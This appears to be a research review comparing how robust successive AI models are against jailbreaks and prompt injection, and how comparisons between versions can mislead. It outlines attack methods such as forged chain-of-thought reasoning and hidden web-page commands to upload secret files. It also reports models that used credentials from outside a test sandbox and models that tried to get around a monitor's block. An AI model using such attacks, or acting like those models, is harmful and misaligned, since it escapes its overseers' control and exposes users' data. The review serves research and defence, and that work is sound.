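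Eight months later, Anthropic released Haiku 5.5, a cheaper model for quick and repetitive work. Help Net Security's *Anthropic's new budget model gets much better at ignoring hidden commands* (2026) reports that it largely matched the company's most capable models against adaptive attackers. However, it was less resistant than Sonnet 5.5 and Opus 5.5 on a Gray Swan benchmark, and most of its remaining vulnerability was in graphical computer use. Haiku 5.5 is not the successor to Opus 4.6, which belongs to a different product line, but the two models shared this weak spot.

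A model can get better at resisting planted text while getting worse at refusing harmful requests from its own user. Opus 5.5 did at least as well as Opus 5 on every injection test, yet in coding and computer-use settings it refused malicious requests least often of all the models Anthropic compared. Anthropic adds that it is more likely than previous models to follow some malicious instructions. It also helped most often with legitimate and dual-use security work, so some of the lost refusals may be a side effect of greater usefulness. Similarly, GPT-5.6 improved greatly against GPT-Red's injections but almost not at all against jailbreaks.

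Haiku 5.5 refused 84.3% of malicious coding requests, up from 66.6% for Haiku 4.5, and 82.6% of harmful computer-use requests, up from 58.9%.

In longer conversations, where a user leads the model towards harm step by step, the two new models changed in nearly opposite ways from their predecessors. Opus 5.5 improved on biological weapons and got worse on surveillance and influence operations. Haiku 5.5 improved on surveillance and influence operations and got worse on weapons when Anthropic tested it without a system prompt. Although Anthropic released the two models within about two weeks of each other, the changes in Opus would not have helped to predict the changes in Haiku.

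Anthropic released its newest models, Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2, in November 2026. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) explains that they too share one underlying model, and that Fable has stronger safeguards against misuse in cybersecurity and biology. According to Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026), Anthropic regards Fable 5.2's safeguards as just as robust as Fable 5.1's, although they blocked about 55% fewer requests in early testing. That claim covers only the classifiers around the model, not how the model itself handles an attack.

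In one test with no attacker, Anthropic gave successive models more than 1,800 tasks in a deliberately weakened sandbox, a closed-off computer environment. Most of the tasks could only be solved by breaking out. Mythos 5 used credentials or files from outside the sandbox in 39% of scenarios, Mythos 5.1 in 21% and Mythos 5.2 in 3.1%. The rate roughly halved, then fell almost sevenfold, so projecting the first drop forward would have given a poor estimate of Mythos 5.2's rate.

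In *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, a commentary on the models' system card, Zvi Mowshowitz notes that scores on some tests of harmful content also fell in the same release, although most of the scores remain very high. He suspects that the model's answer is often right and the scoring guide wrong.

### Measuring effort when every model breaks

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) reported in its December 2025 *Frontier AI Trends Report* that its experts had found a universal jailbreak, a method that works across many harmful requests, for every system they had tested. However, the expert time needed to find one for biological misuse rose about 40-fold between two models released six months apart, from minutes to several hours.

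A forecast that the next model would have a universal jailbreak was right every time, but a forecast of the effort needed to find one could have been off by a factor of 40. Measuring effort is useful because it still distinguishes between models when attackers succeed against all of them. But the hours experts need also depend on who the experts are and what they learned from the previous model.

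### How small updates behave

Weaknesses should be most likely to carry over between two versions of nearly the same model. OpenAI reported that the August 2026 versions of Sol and Luna in ChatGPT matched recent ChatGPT models in resisting jailbreaks and known injection attacks. It mainly compared them with GPT-5.5 Instant, the ChatGPT model they replaced. It published no scores for the July version of Sol on the same tests, so the results don't show how much the update changed Sol's resistance.

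OpenAI did rely on the earlier model in one area. It skipped testing whether the August models could speed up AI research because Sol's abilities were similar to those of the July version, which had fallen below the company's threshold. It ran two of the same biology tests on both versions, and the scores were close, at 7.6% in July and 5.3% in August on one test and 13.7% and 12.6% on the other. Those tests measure what a model can do, so close scores don't imply that its resistance to attackers has stayed the same.

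Small updates can also change safety results a lot. OpenAI tests its models with simulated users who adapt over a long conversation and try to draw out harmful replies about self-harm. GPT-5.5 Instant broke policy in 14.8% of its messages after a May 2026 update and in 3.3% after a June update. The August version of GPT-5.6 Sol broke policy in 9.9%. OpenAI calls this a statistically significant regression, though it saw no such increase in its trials with real users. The June update to GPT-5.5 Instant changed the rate more than the move to GPT-5.6 Sol did.

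Robustness changed unevenly between model versions well before automated attackers reached their present strength. *Robustness Over Time* (Yugeng Liu and colleagues, 2023) compared successive versions of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, and models from Meta's LLaMA family, on three kinds of failure: misclassifying altered text, complying with jailbreaks and making things up. A later version of GPT-3.5 resisted jailbreaks better but did worse on the other two. GPT-4 gradually became more robust overall. Larger LLaMA models were not consistently more robust than smaller ones. These models are long obsolete, but the mixed pattern has recurred in Gemma and Claude.

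### What replay and fresh search reveal

Of these series, only Mitra's includes both replay and a new search for every generation. On Gemma 3 and Gemma 4, replayed attacks succeeded less than a quarter as often as attacks from a new search. A low replay success rate is therefore weak evidence that a successor is safe, as OpenAI's saturated Connectors test also showed. A high rate is more informative to a developer, because a new search can start from the attacks that still work.

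Results vary more in repeated tests that allow new or repeated attempts. Attack success fell steadily across the Claude models, barely changed between GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol on Gray Swan's benchmark, and rose and then fell in Gemma. The developers' training choices probably account for much of this, but a forecaster who knew only the predecessor's rate could not have predicted which of these patterns would occur. For Gemma, forecasts based on that rate alone were off by 2 to 21 percentage points.

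Models sometimes stayed weak in the same areas even after their overall vulnerability fell. Misinformation remained a problem in Gemma 4, and graphical computer use remained a weak area for Claude models even as injection rates dropped. Cybercrime was an exception. It had been Gemma's weakest category for three generations, but the weakness almost disappeared in the fourth.

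## Why would a successor inherit a weakness, and what removes it?

Attack success rates don't explain why Gemma's weakness on cybercrime lasted for three generations or why it then almost disappeared.

A successor might inherit a weakness because the developer built the new model from its predecessor's weights or trained both models on similar data. Both models might also share a flaw that language models generally have. Training a new model from scratch could remove a weakness stored in the weights, but a general flaw would probably survive.

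### Shared weights

A developer can build a successor by fine-tuning the older model, which means training it further. The successor starts with all of the older model's weights, so it may keep the same weaknesses. Tan, Wen and colleagues (2025) tested this in *One Leak Away*. They fine-tuned eight openly available chat models separately on five sets of examples, such as coding problems and mathematics, to make five new versions of each model.

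They then generated jailbreaks on the base models with a method that adds a string of text to a harmful request and adjusts the string until the model complies. Jailbreaks made on a base model worked better on its fine-tuned versions than jailbreaks made on an unrelated model.

In the same experiments, jailbreaks found on a base model succeeded on its fine-tuned versions 9.4% to 39.6% of the time, depending on the base. The same method run directly on the fine-tuned versions succeeded 29.6% to 70.2% of the time. For each base, replayed jailbreaks succeeded between a third and a little over half as often as fresh ones. In Mitra's study of Gemma 3 and Gemma 4, replays succeeded less than a quarter as often. The two studies used different attacks, but the difference is in the direction one would expect if shared weights preserve weaknesses.

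Tan and colleagues could also predict which jailbreaks would carry over by training a simple classifier on the base model's internal activations, the numbers it computes while it reads a prompt. For Llama 2 7B, the classifier's accuracy was about 75% or higher on a fine-tuned version whose results it had not seen. The researchers then used these signals to steer the search for new jailbreaks. Average success on the fine-tuned versions rose to between 62.6% and 89.0%, although the attack never queried the version it targeted.

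Inheritance through weights is therefore well tested, but the explanation for it is less certain. Tan and colleagues suggest that ordinary fine-tuning leaves the parts of the model that handle safety, and their gaps, largely in place. Their fine-tuning included no training against attacks, so the results show what happens when a developer does nothing about a weakness. A commercial successor usually also gets new safety training.

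### Similar training

Two models can also share weaknesses without sharing weights. In *Jailbreak Strength and Model Similarity Predict Transferability*, Angell, Brinkmann and He (2025) gave 10,329 jailbreak prompts to each of 20 open models from the Llama, Qwen and Gemma families and collected ten answers per prompt.

The measure of how alike two models are uses 10,000 harmless prompts. For each prompt, it finds the 100 others that each model represents most similarly to it, and checks how much the two models' lists overlap. Two models that group the same prompts together get a high score, even if they differ in size.

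The researchers then tested how well a jailbreak's strength on one model predicted its success on another. Across the 380 pairings, prediction was never poor between very similar models. Some dissimilar models were also vulnerable to the same jailbreaks, so similarity isn't the only cause. Similarity and prediction were more closely related among models with at least 14 billion parameters.

A correlation like this could have many causes, so Angell and colleagues also ran an experiment. They trained a student model on a teacher model's answers to 52,000 harmless instructions, and added the student's own refusals of harmful requests to preserve its safety training. In the pair with the largest change, the overlap between the models rose from 0.28 to 0.42. In all three pairs, jailbreaks that worked on the student became more likely to work on the teacher, although the student had never seen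 the teacher's answer to a harmful request.

A developer that trains a new model partly on an older model's answers might therefore pass on weaknesses, even if those answers are harmless. This is an inference, because Angell and colleagues tested transfer from student to teacher, not from an old model to its replacement.

Results from commercial models are consistent with this explanation. Zou and colleagues (2025), in *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment*, replayed attacks from a large public competition across many models. Models from the same developer tended to be vulnerable to the same attacks, for example Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, or GPT-4o and GPT-4.5. Such pairs may share data, training methods and weights, and outsiders can't tell which of these cause the shared vulnerability.

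In a later replay, attacks also succeeded much less often on the newer of two models in one product line. Dziemian and colleagues sent 2,679 successful attacks from their competition to every model in it and to Gemini 3 Pro, which had not taken part. The attacks worked 45% of the time on Gemini 2.5 Pro and 16% of the time on its successor, Gemini 3 Pro. Some of the attacks had been developed against Gemini 2.5 Pro, which raises its figure, but none had been developed against Gemini 3 Pro.

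### Role confusion

A weakness could also persist because language models in general have trouble telling who wrote a piece of text. A model receives its instructions, the user's messages, web pages and its own earlier reasoning as one stream of text. Markers called role tags label each part so that the model can give a user's command priority over one on a web page.

Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell (2026) argue in *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion* that models rely more on how text sounds than on these tags. A model then gives text that sounds like a user the authority of a user, even if the text's tag marks it as part of a web page. They call this role confusion.

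To measure it, they wrapped identical passages of ordinary web text in five tags: system, user, reasoning, answer and tool output. They trained a classifier to identify the tag from the model's internal activations. Because the passages were identical, the classifier could learn only how the tags affected the activations.

They then applied the classifier to a short conversation about gardening. With the correct tags in place, it gave the model's reasoning an average probability of 85% of being reasoning. This fell only to 83% when they removed all the tags. When they wrapped the whole conversation in user tags, it was 85%, and the probability that the same text came from the user was only 2%. The classifier relied more on the style of the text than on its tags.

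The result held for other roles and models. In 200 real conversations, the researchers relabelled users' messages as tool output, the channel through which indirect prompt injections reach a model. Across four open models, the activations still registered the messages as user text with a probability of 76% to 88%.

Ye and colleagues also built an attack on this basis. It adds forged reasoning to a harmful request, much like the fake chain of thought that GPT-Red learned to write. They tested it on six OpenAI models, including three from the GPT-5 family, that had almost always refused the same 313 requests. The attack raised the success rate from 0–4% to an average of 60%. Absurd reasons, such as the colour of the user's shirt, worked about as well as plausible ones. When the researchers kept the argument but rewrote it so that it no longer sounded like the model's own reasoning, the success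 rate fell from 61% to 10%.

In a separate test, the researchers gave agents a web page with a hidden command to upload a secret file. They presented the command in 212 ways, for example with a sentence stating that the user had written it. They ran 1,000 attempts and grouped them by how strongly the model's activations registered the command as user text. The attack succeeded 2% of the time in the lowest group and 70% in the highest.

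The experiment showed that style has an effect, because the rewriting changed the style and kept the argument. The activations correlated strongly with success, and the correlation held even among attempts that all claimed to come from the user. The idea that role confusion accounts for most prompt injection is still conjecture. Ye and colleagues list it as an open question, and they examined the activations of only four models, with 20 to 120 billion parameters.

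The competition data give some independent support. Dziemian and colleagues sorted the participants' attacks into 27 strategies, and fake chains of thought had the highest success rate, at 4.3% per attempt. They worked on OpenAI's models, Claude models and open models. Another group of 63 nearly identical attacks, which claimed the conversation was taking place in a simulation, worked on nine models and in 21 of the 41 scenarios. Weaknesses shared by different companies' models are unlikely to come from one developer's data.

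How a model resists attacks matters for its successor. Ye and colleagues distinguish between recognising where text comes from, which should also protect against new attacks, and memorising what known attacks look like. They conclude that current defences mostly rely on memorisation. If so, each generation could resist the known attacks and still inherit the underlying weakness.

GPT-5.6 is a hard case for this argument, because it resisted nearly all fake chain-of-thought attacks after training on GPT-Red's attacks. It may have become much better at telling its own reasoning from forgeries, or it may have learned what GPT-Red's forgeries look like. Success rates alone are not enough to tell which explanation is right. Ye and colleagues suggest using their classifiers to test whether a defence changes how a model represents roles, and OpenAI could run that test on GPT-5.6.

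### Does a more capable model resist better?

A successor is usually more capable than its predecessor, and greater capability might protect it without any special training. Panfilov, Kassianik and colleagues (2025), in *Capability-Based Scaling Trends for LLM-Based Red-Teaming*, had language models try to jailbreak other language models in more than 600 pairings. They first retrained the attacking models to remove their refusals, so that an attacker would not fail by declining to take part. They measured capability with MMLU-Pro, a hard multiple-choice exam covering many subjects.

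More capable models were better attackers and also harder targets, so attack success depended on the gap between the attacker's and the target's exam scores. Success fell slowly as the target's score approached the attacker's, and sharply once the target's score was higher.

The researchers fitted a curve to this relationship. It uses the logit of a score *p*, which is log(*p*/(1 − *p*)). The capability gap is the attacker's logit minus the target's, and the typical fitted curve is:

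logit(success rate) = 1.73 × gap − 0.79

The success rate here is the share of harmful requests for which at least one of up to 25 attempts worked. For an attacker that scores 62% on the exam, about as high as the best attacker in the study, the formula gives these predictions:

| Target's exam score | Predicted success rate |
|---|---|
| 45% | 60% |
| 62% | 31% |
| 75% | 14% |
| 85% | 5% |

If a predecessor scores 62% and its successor 75%, the same attacker's success rate should fall by more than half, even if the developer does nothing else. If the developer also upgrades the attacker, the gap between attacker and target may stay the same, and so would the predicted success rate.

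This could account for part of GPT-Red's poor results against GPT-5.6, since OpenAI built GPT-Red from the older GPT-5.5. But GPT-5.6 Sol did hardly any better than GPT-5.5 on Gray Swan's benchmark, so capability alone seems to have provided little protection there. GPT-Red was also specially trained to attack, and Panfilov and colleagues warn that an exam score may understate how good such an attacker is.

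But in a public competition that Zou and colleagues ran in March and April 2025, a model's robustness was only weakly linked to its size or capability. Almost 2,000 participants made about 1.8 million attempts to attack 22 models in 44 scenarios. More than 60,000 attempts got a model to break its rules, and participants broke every model. GPT-4.5 was about ten times the size of GPT-4o and did better on capability tests, but it was not correspondingly harder to attack. o3-mini and o4-mini had similar capabilities but very different robustness. Letting a model reason for longer made Claude 3.7 Sonnet slightly more robust and hardly helped o3-mini.

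The later competition had a similar result. Dziemian and colleagues compared the models' attack success rates with their scores on a test of graduate-level science and found a correlation of −0.31. More capable models were slightly harder to attack, but with 13 models that could easily be chance. The developer seemed to matter more. In *INFUSE* (2026), a benchmark of indirect prompt injection, attacks succeeded 8.4% of the time against Claude Haiku 4.5, 33.8% against GPT-4o-mini and 41.9% against a preview version of Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite.

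The two kinds of evidence may be compatible. Panfilov and colleagues compared models from very weak to very strong, while the competitions covered a narrower range of leading models, where differences in training could easily outweigh differences in capability. The competitions also used human attackers, who share tricks and carry lessons from one target to the next. On the capability-gap view, they would lose their advantage only when models became clearly more capable than they are. Nobody has tested this explanation directly. Panfilov and colleagues forecast that human attackers will become less effective, but they assume that a human attacker is equivalent to a score of 89.8% on their exam.

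### Training on kinds of attack

If greater capability doesn't reliably remove a weakness, training might, but it matters which attacks are used. *PIPETTE* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2026), a study from the University of Waterloo, Zhejiang University and KTH Royal Institute of Technology, examines whether a larger collection of successful attacks makes a better defence.

The researchers ran two existing automated attackers, RL-Hammer and PISmith, against a small open model, Qwen3-4B, on 560 practice tasks. PISmith succeeded on 68.75% of the tasks and produced 7,132 successful attacks. RL-Hammer succeeded on 33.39% and produced 4,282. They trained one copy of the model on each set of attacks and tested both copies on 40 new tasks, using three attack methods that neither copy had been trained on.

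The most successful of the three methods beat the copy trained on the larger collection in 47.5% of the tasks and the copy trained on the smaller one in 27.5%. Zorz (2026), in *Your AI red team may be finding the same prompt injection*, explains that the 40 tasks were deliberately hard to defend, because simple attacks had worked on all of them when the model had no protection. The rates therefore do not estimate everyday risk.

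The researchers repeated the comparison on another model, Llama 3.1 8B, using two training methods. In reinforcement learning, the model earned a reward for finishing the user's task without obeying the attacker. In supervised training, it learned to copy recordings of correct behaviour. They also built their own attacker, PIPETTE-Red. The table shows how many of the 40 tasks attackers hijacked in the worst case.

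| Model | Source of training attacks | Attacks collected | Hijacked after reinforcement learning | Hijacked after supervised training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | RL-Hammer | 4,282 | 11 | 6 |
| Qwen3-4B | PISmith | 7,132 | 19 | 5 |
| Qwen3-4B | PIPETTE-Red | 8,299 | 8 | 1 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | RL-Hammer | 1,671 | 10 | 6 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | PISmith | 1,783 | 11 | 8 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | PIPETTE-Red | 2,112 | 4 | 2 |

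PISmith's larger collection gave a worse defence than RL-Hammer's in three of the four comparisons, but only one of the gaps is large. The other two, of one task and two tasks, could easily be luck. The safer conclusion is that a larger collection doesn't guarantee a stronger defence. PIPETTE-Red's collections were the largest of all and gave the best defence every time, so size was not harmful in itself.

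He and colleagues think the difference comes from how varied the attacks are. An attacker rewarded for each success tends to find one trick that works and reuse it across tasks. Both older attackers had safeguards against repetition, but these compared wording, so an attacker could satisfy them by rephrasing the same trick. GPT-Red had a similar problem when it trained against a single defender, so OpenAI added more defenders.

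PIPETTE-Red instead earns an extra reward for using a new technique. A language model describes how each successful attack works, such as by pretending the user's task is already finished, and the system groups these descriptions into a list of techniques. When a new attack succeeds, another language model scores how well the listed techniques explain it, and the attacker earns more if they explain it poorly. The system regularly updates the list, so a technique stops earning the extra reward once it is listed.

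The researchers used the same scoring to measure each collection's coverage, meaning how well its techniques explained a set of attacks that none of the attackers had produced. On a scale from 0 to 1, RL-Hammer's coverage levelled off at about 0.20 for Qwen3-4B, while PIPETTE-Red's reached about 0.60. PISmith's coverage stopped improving early. These results fit the explanation but don't prove it. The researchers have not checked the scores against human judgement, and they don't claim that low variety is the only reason for the weaker defences.

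The supervised results also need careful interpretation because a model can avoid hijacking by doing less. After supervised training on RL-Hammer's attacks, Llama completed only 15.5% of ordinary tasks, down from 40.2%. To avoid this, the full PIPETTE system trains the model to check whether outside text contains instructions and whether each planned action serves the user's request. Qwen3-4B completed slightly more ordinary tasks after this training than before. Attackers that could revise their attacks about 250 times per task succeeded on 0% to 10% of the 40 tasks against each of three models. Against gpt-oss-20b, the stronger attacker's success rate fell from 92.5% to 10%.

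### How a weakness can come back

A developer can also lose protection that an earlier model had. In the study by Panfilov and colleagues, four early Llama models (three versions of Llama 2, and Llama 3 8B) were far more robust than their exam scores predicted, but later Llama models were not. The researchers suspect that Meta trained the early models to refuse unusually often, or trained them on attacks, and that later training did not have the same effect. A change in training might also explain why Gemma 3 was more vulnerable than Gemma 2, but we can't tell from the success rates what Google changed.

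Experiments show that later training can undo protection. Panfilov and colleagues needed only about 1,500 harmful examples to strip the refusals from their attacking models. A developer would not do this deliberately. But even when Angell and colleagues trained on harmless data, they mixed in thousands of refusals because earlier research had found that fine-tuning can weaken a model's safety training.

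New tools and inputs can expose a model to attacks that its predecessor never faced. In the 2025 competition, attacks typed by the user succeeded 5.7% of the time, while attacks hidden in outside content succeeded 27.1% of the time. A successor that starts to read web pages or email therefore faces a more effective kind of attack, even if it handles users' messages as well as its predecessor did. In the later competition, attacks on Gemini 2.5 Pro succeeded 16.2% of the time when it operated a computer through its screen and 8.9% of the time when it called software tools. The most successful strategies also differed between settings, so training against attacks in one setting may do little to protect a model in another.

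Sometimes attackers exploit the new feature itself. Developers gave models a separate role for reasoning so that the models could work through a problem before answering. Models treat text in that role as their own conclusions, and a forged chain of thought works by imitating that text. An older model without the role would have had no such reasoning to imitate. Ye and colleagues suggest studying whether more roles could improve models. If developers added a role with special authority, attackers might imitate it in the same way, though that is conjecture.

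The effect of a new architecture is the least certain. The findings of Angell and colleagues suggest that fewer old jailbreaks would carry over if the redesigned model represented text very differently from its predecessor. But the redesign might also discard protection trained into the old model, or create weaknesses that no existing attack exploits. None of these studies isolated the effect of changing the architecture between a model and its successor.

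Even successful training against attacks may leave a model with new weak spots. He et al. ran only one round of attacking the original model and training on the results. They note that one round can't reveal vulnerabilities that appear only in the hardened model, and leave repeated rounds to future work.

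## When is a comparison between the old model and the new one misleading?

Giving two models the same test can still put the older one at a disadvantage. This can mislead a developer that has trained the new model to resist its predecessor's weaknesses and wants to measure the improvement.

### Attacks that testers kept because they worked

Suppose a tester has 1,000 attacks, and each has a 10% chance of working on any given model, regardless of whether it works on another. The tester tries all 1,000 on the old model and keeps the 100 that work. When the new model arrives, the tester replays those 100 attacks on both models.

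A comparison between the old model and the new one is misleading when the attacks were chosen because they worked on the old model. Suppose a tester tries 1,000 attacks on the old model, saves the 100 that work, and runs only those on the new model, where about 10 work. The attack success rate seems to have fallen from 100% to 10%, but the two models are equally vulnerable, because about 100 of the original 1,000 attacks would work on the new model too.

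This distortion is called selection on success. In the example, the new model's 10% is correct, but the old model's 100% is wrong because the tester discarded the 900 attacks it resisted. If the tester had replayed all 1,000, both models would have scored 10%.

Real models share some weaknesses, which reduces the distortion. Suppose 50 of the 1,000 attacks work on every model, and each of the other 950 has about a 5% chance of working on a given model. The tester again finds about 100 that work on the old model. Of these, the 50 general attacks also work on the new model, along with two or three of the others.

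| How attacks carry over | Saved attacks that work on the old model | Saved attacks that work on the new model | Attacks a fresh search finds on either model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Not at all, except by chance | 100% | 10% | 100 |
| Half of the successful ones work on every model | 100% | 53% | 100 |
| All the successful ones work on every model | 100% | 100% | 100 |

The models are equally vulnerable in every row. A tester who sees 53% on the new model can't tell from that number whether the model is more robust or has different weaknesses.

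GPT-5.6's tests involved some selection of this kind, because Wallace and colleagues kept the stronger half of GPT-Red's attacks. They measured strength over several tries, so one lucky success was unlikely to get an attack into the test, but some attacks may still have suited that particular defender.

### GPT-6 Astra's jailbreak scores

Selection matters more for the fixed set of jailbreak prompts that OpenAI used to test GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026. GPT-Red and other attackers wrote the prompts after being told to jailbreak earlier GPT models. OpenAI then tested each model without the extra safeguards in its products and measured how often the model refused to give unsafe help.

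| Topic of the prompts | GPT-5.5 Thinking refused | GPT-5.6 Sol refused | GPT-6 Astra refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biology, high risk | 11.5% | 5.8% | 97.3% |
| Biology, severe | 12.1% | 10.3% | 98.2% |
| Violence, moderate | 22.3% | 21.6% | 94.7% |
| Violence, severe | 38.0% | 48.3% | 98.3% |
| Cybersecurity | 57.0% | 59.0% | 91.5% |

OpenAI says in the system card that the older models' lower scores are expected because the attackers designed the prompts to break earlier models, and that the scores do not represent how those models handle real traffic.

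The cybersecurity figures first appeared two days earlier, in OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), without that explanation. Fortune (2026) cited them as evidence that Astra is more likely than GPT-5.6 Sol to refuse inappropriate requests. The 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol applies only to prompts that attackers wrote to get past similar models, but a reader could easily conclude that it helps with four in ten harmful hacking requests.

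Other tests in the system card show how much the choice of prompts matters. GPT-5.6 Sol refused only 10.3% of the severe biology jailbreaks, but it responded safely to 94.3% of severe requests in a separate test of biology refusals. In cybersecurity, Astra did slightly worse than GPT-5.6 Sol on two of three other safety tests. On one of them, Production Chat, GPT-5.6 Sol scored 98.3% and Astra 97.0%.

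The jailbreak scores show that prompts which often worked on earlier models rarely work on Astra. Random variation in the sample of prompts can't explain the difference in cybersecurity scores, because the 95% confidence intervals are far apart (53.9–64.1% for GPT-5.6 Sol and 88.4–94.4% for Astra). But these intervals don't account for how the attackers came up with the prompts.

The scores are also evidence that Astra did more than memorise the attacks in its training. Half of the prompts in each category came from an attacker that OpenAI had not used to generate training data. To score 91.5% overall on cybersecurity, Astra must have refused at least 83% of that attacker's prompts, even if it refused all the others. For high-risk biology, the minimum is about 95%.

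The held-out attacker still does not remove the selection problem, because it too targeted past models. A model that nobody targeted can resist most replayed attacks without being any more robust. In Mitra's study, Gemma 3 resisted at least 92% of the attacks found on Gemma 2, but a new search showed it was the more vulnerable of the two. Astra's 91.5% is about the same, so on its own it does not show that a new search would find fewer attacks on Astra than on GPT-5.6 Sol.

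In *GPT-6 Astra the system card alignment and what comes next*, Zvi Mowshowitz calls comparing Astra with older models "sort of cheating" because the attackers had targeted those models and Astra could "move last".

When OpenAI tested Astra together with its safeguards, known cybersecurity jailbreaks and systematic variations on them produced no qualifying exploits on a benchmark called ExploitBench. But searches for new techniques found jailbreaks that got Astra to help develop exploits, and OpenAI then added protections against them. These searches had access to Astra's private reasoning and the safeguards' internal policies, which would make them more effective than most outside attackers.

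### An attacker that practised on only one of the models

A new search avoids the bias of replaying old attacks, but the attacker may still be better prepared for one model than for the other, as it was when OpenAI compared GPT-5.6 with its predecessors.

| | GPT-5.5 | GPT-5.6 |
|---|---|---|
| Did GPT-Red train against this model? | Yes | No |
| Did this model train on GPT-Red's attacks? | Only on attacks from weaker, earlier versions | Yes |

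GPT-Red had trained against GPT-5.5 and could learn its particular weaknesses. It faced GPT-5.6 only in the test, where it could try out attacks but not train. GPT-5.6 had also learned from GPT-Red's attacks and could have learned to recognise their patterns. Both differences lower GPT-Red's success on GPT-5.6 relative to GPT-5.5, which widens the gap between the models.

How much each contributed is unknown. Practice mattered a lot in the smaller experiments where only the attacker trained, but GPT-Red trained against many defenders, so it should depend less on practice with any one of them.

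The timing of the test also favoured GPT-5.6. In the smaller self-play experiments, the attacker's success rate fell whenever the defender caught up, then rose again. OpenAI measured GPT-Red's success on GPT-5.6 after GPT-5.6 had learned from it and before GPT-Red had trained again. The low rate could be a lasting change or another temporary dip.

To find out, OpenAI could retrain the attacker on the successor and then measure again:

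1. Make two copies of GPT-Red. Train one further against GPT-5.6 and the other against GPT-5.5, with the same amount of computing power. Neither target model changes during this training.
2. Test each copy on the model it trained against, in scenarios that neither the attackers nor the models saw in training.
3. Use the same judge, the same number of attempts and the same settings for both models, and count the share of scenarios that each attacker breaks.
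4. Repeat the test at several points in the training to see whether success is still rising.

Suppose the retrained attackers broke 60 of 100 scenarios on GPT-5.5 and 55 on GPT-5.6. Most of the original gap would then have come from GPT-Red not having trained against GPT-5.6. If they instead broke 60 and 10, GPT-5.6 would be much harder to attack, even for an attacker trained against it. If no copy were also trained against GPT-5.5, a low rate on GPT-5.6 could mean that the extra training was too short to help.

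Testing with the retrained attacker would show whether GPT-5.6's adversarial training still helps once the attacker has had time to adapt, as real attackers will. The test would rightly leave that training in place, because it is part of the model.

OpenAI's next comparison may have had the same problem. OpenAI reports that Astra resisted 99.79% of GPT-Red's indirect injection attempts, up from 96.23% for GPT-5.6 Sol. It reused the GPT-Red evaluations introduced with GPT-5.6, so the attacker may not have trained against GPT-5.6 since then. If a developer keeps the same attacker while training each new model on its attacks, that attacker's success rate can keep falling even if a better attacker would succeed as often as before.

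### Conditions for comparing two rates

Chouldechova and colleagues set out conditions under which attack success rates can be compared. They treat each rate as an estimate of the probability that an attack succeeds, given a definition of success, a range of harmful goals, the attacker's resources and a rule for combining attempts.

Two rates are comparable if comparing the underlying probabilities would make sense (conceptual coherence) and each rate accurately measures its own probability (measurement validity). Chouldechova and colleagues give the analogy of a medical trial that measures two-year survival for a new drug and three-year survival for the old one. Comparing those results would be meaningless however many patients took part.

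Replaying saved attacks fails the condition of conceptual coherence because it measures a different probability for each model. The old model faces attacks that were developed on it, while the new one faces attacks borrowed from the old model. Using more prompts would not make the two probabilities comparable.

A difference in the number of attempts breaks the same condition. Chouldechova and colleagues examined a study that reported 89% success for a new jailbreak method and 31% for an older one on the same Llama 2 model. The older method was scored on one answer per request, and the new one on the best of 392. A request with a 1% chance of success on each try would succeed at least once in 392 tries about 98% of the time. A developer would make the same mistake by testing its old model with hundreds of attempts per scenario and its new one with 15.

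Measurement validity depends heavily on the judge. Suppose attacks on each of two models truly succeed half the time, and the tester has 100 answers from each, 50 harmful and 50 harmless. The judge makes 20 mistakes on each model, but they are different kinds of mistakes:

| | Old model | New model |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful answers that the judge catches | 45 of 50 | 38 of 50 |
| Harmless answers that it wrongly flags | 15 of 50 | 8 of 50 |
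| Measured attack success rate | 60% | 46% |

The new model looks 14 points safer than the old one, although the two are equally vulnerable and the judge is 80% accurate on both. Chouldechova and colleagues give the general formula. If *α* is the true success rate, *T* the share of harmful answers that the judge catches and *F* the share of harmless answers that it wrongly flags, then on average:

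measured rate = *T* × *α* + *F* × (1 − *α*)

A tester who has estimated *T* and *F* for each model can solve this for the true rate, *α* = (measured rate − *F*) / (*T* − *F*). In the example, that gives 50% for both models.

Judges treat models differently. Chouldechova and colleagues cite earlier research in which two judges often mistook one kind of safe reply from Claude 2.1 for a harmful one, but rarely did so with other models. Other research found that measured success fell as models gave longer answers, perhaps because judges make different errors on long texts. This matters because a successor's style often differs from the old model's. For example, GPT-6 Sol's answers to a set of health questions were about 45% shorter than GPT-5.6 Sol's.

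Judge errors also build up over many attempts. Suppose a judge wrongly flags 1% of harmless answers, and a model counts as broken if the judge flags any of its answers in 50 attempts. A safe model would then appear broken about 39% of the time. OpenAI warns that its jailbreak test has a similar problem, and expects results to vary more when the attacker has many attempts because the grader also has to be right every time.

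The requests can also be invalid. Chouldechova and colleagues examined ten supposedly forbidden requests about political activities from one well-known jailbreak study. Only one clearly broke OpenAI's policy, seven were borderline, and two were plainly allowed. A model that answered all ten could score very badly while doing little wrong.

They recommend that testers define what they want to measure, choose comparable quantities, check that the requests are harmful, and report the judge's error rates separately for each model and attack method.

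### What else changes between releases

Developers often change the details of a test but keep its name. OpenAI warns in its system cards that policies, graders and datasets change over time, so readers should generally not compare scores from different cards. Mitra's results for Gemma also changed sharply when success required a harmful reply instead of just a reply.

A comparison can mislead when the two models' scores come from different reports. In figures from mid-2026, attackers succeeded against GPT-5.6 Sol within 15 attempts 20.0% of the time on Gray Swan's indirect injection benchmark. Astra's system card lists 27.0% for GPT-5.6 Sol and 8.5% for Astra. The attacks or the version of GPT-5.6 Sol may have changed between the two reports. GPT-5.6 Sol's rate is 3.2 times Astra's in the system card, but using the older figure would make it appear only 2.4 times as high.

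A small revision to a test can also change the result. In one of OpenAI's tests without an attacker, a monitor blocks one of the model's actions, and OpenAI counts how often the model tries to get around the block. GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 5% of trials in early September and in 7.3% later that month, after OpenAI slightly updated its set of tests.

A comparison can also mislead when the models were tested at different settings. OpenAI tested the July and August versions of GPT-5.6 Sol at different reasoning settings, so a difference between their results could come from the settings or from the model itself. OpenAI's comparisons use the latest versions of earlier models, whose scores may differ from those it published at launch.

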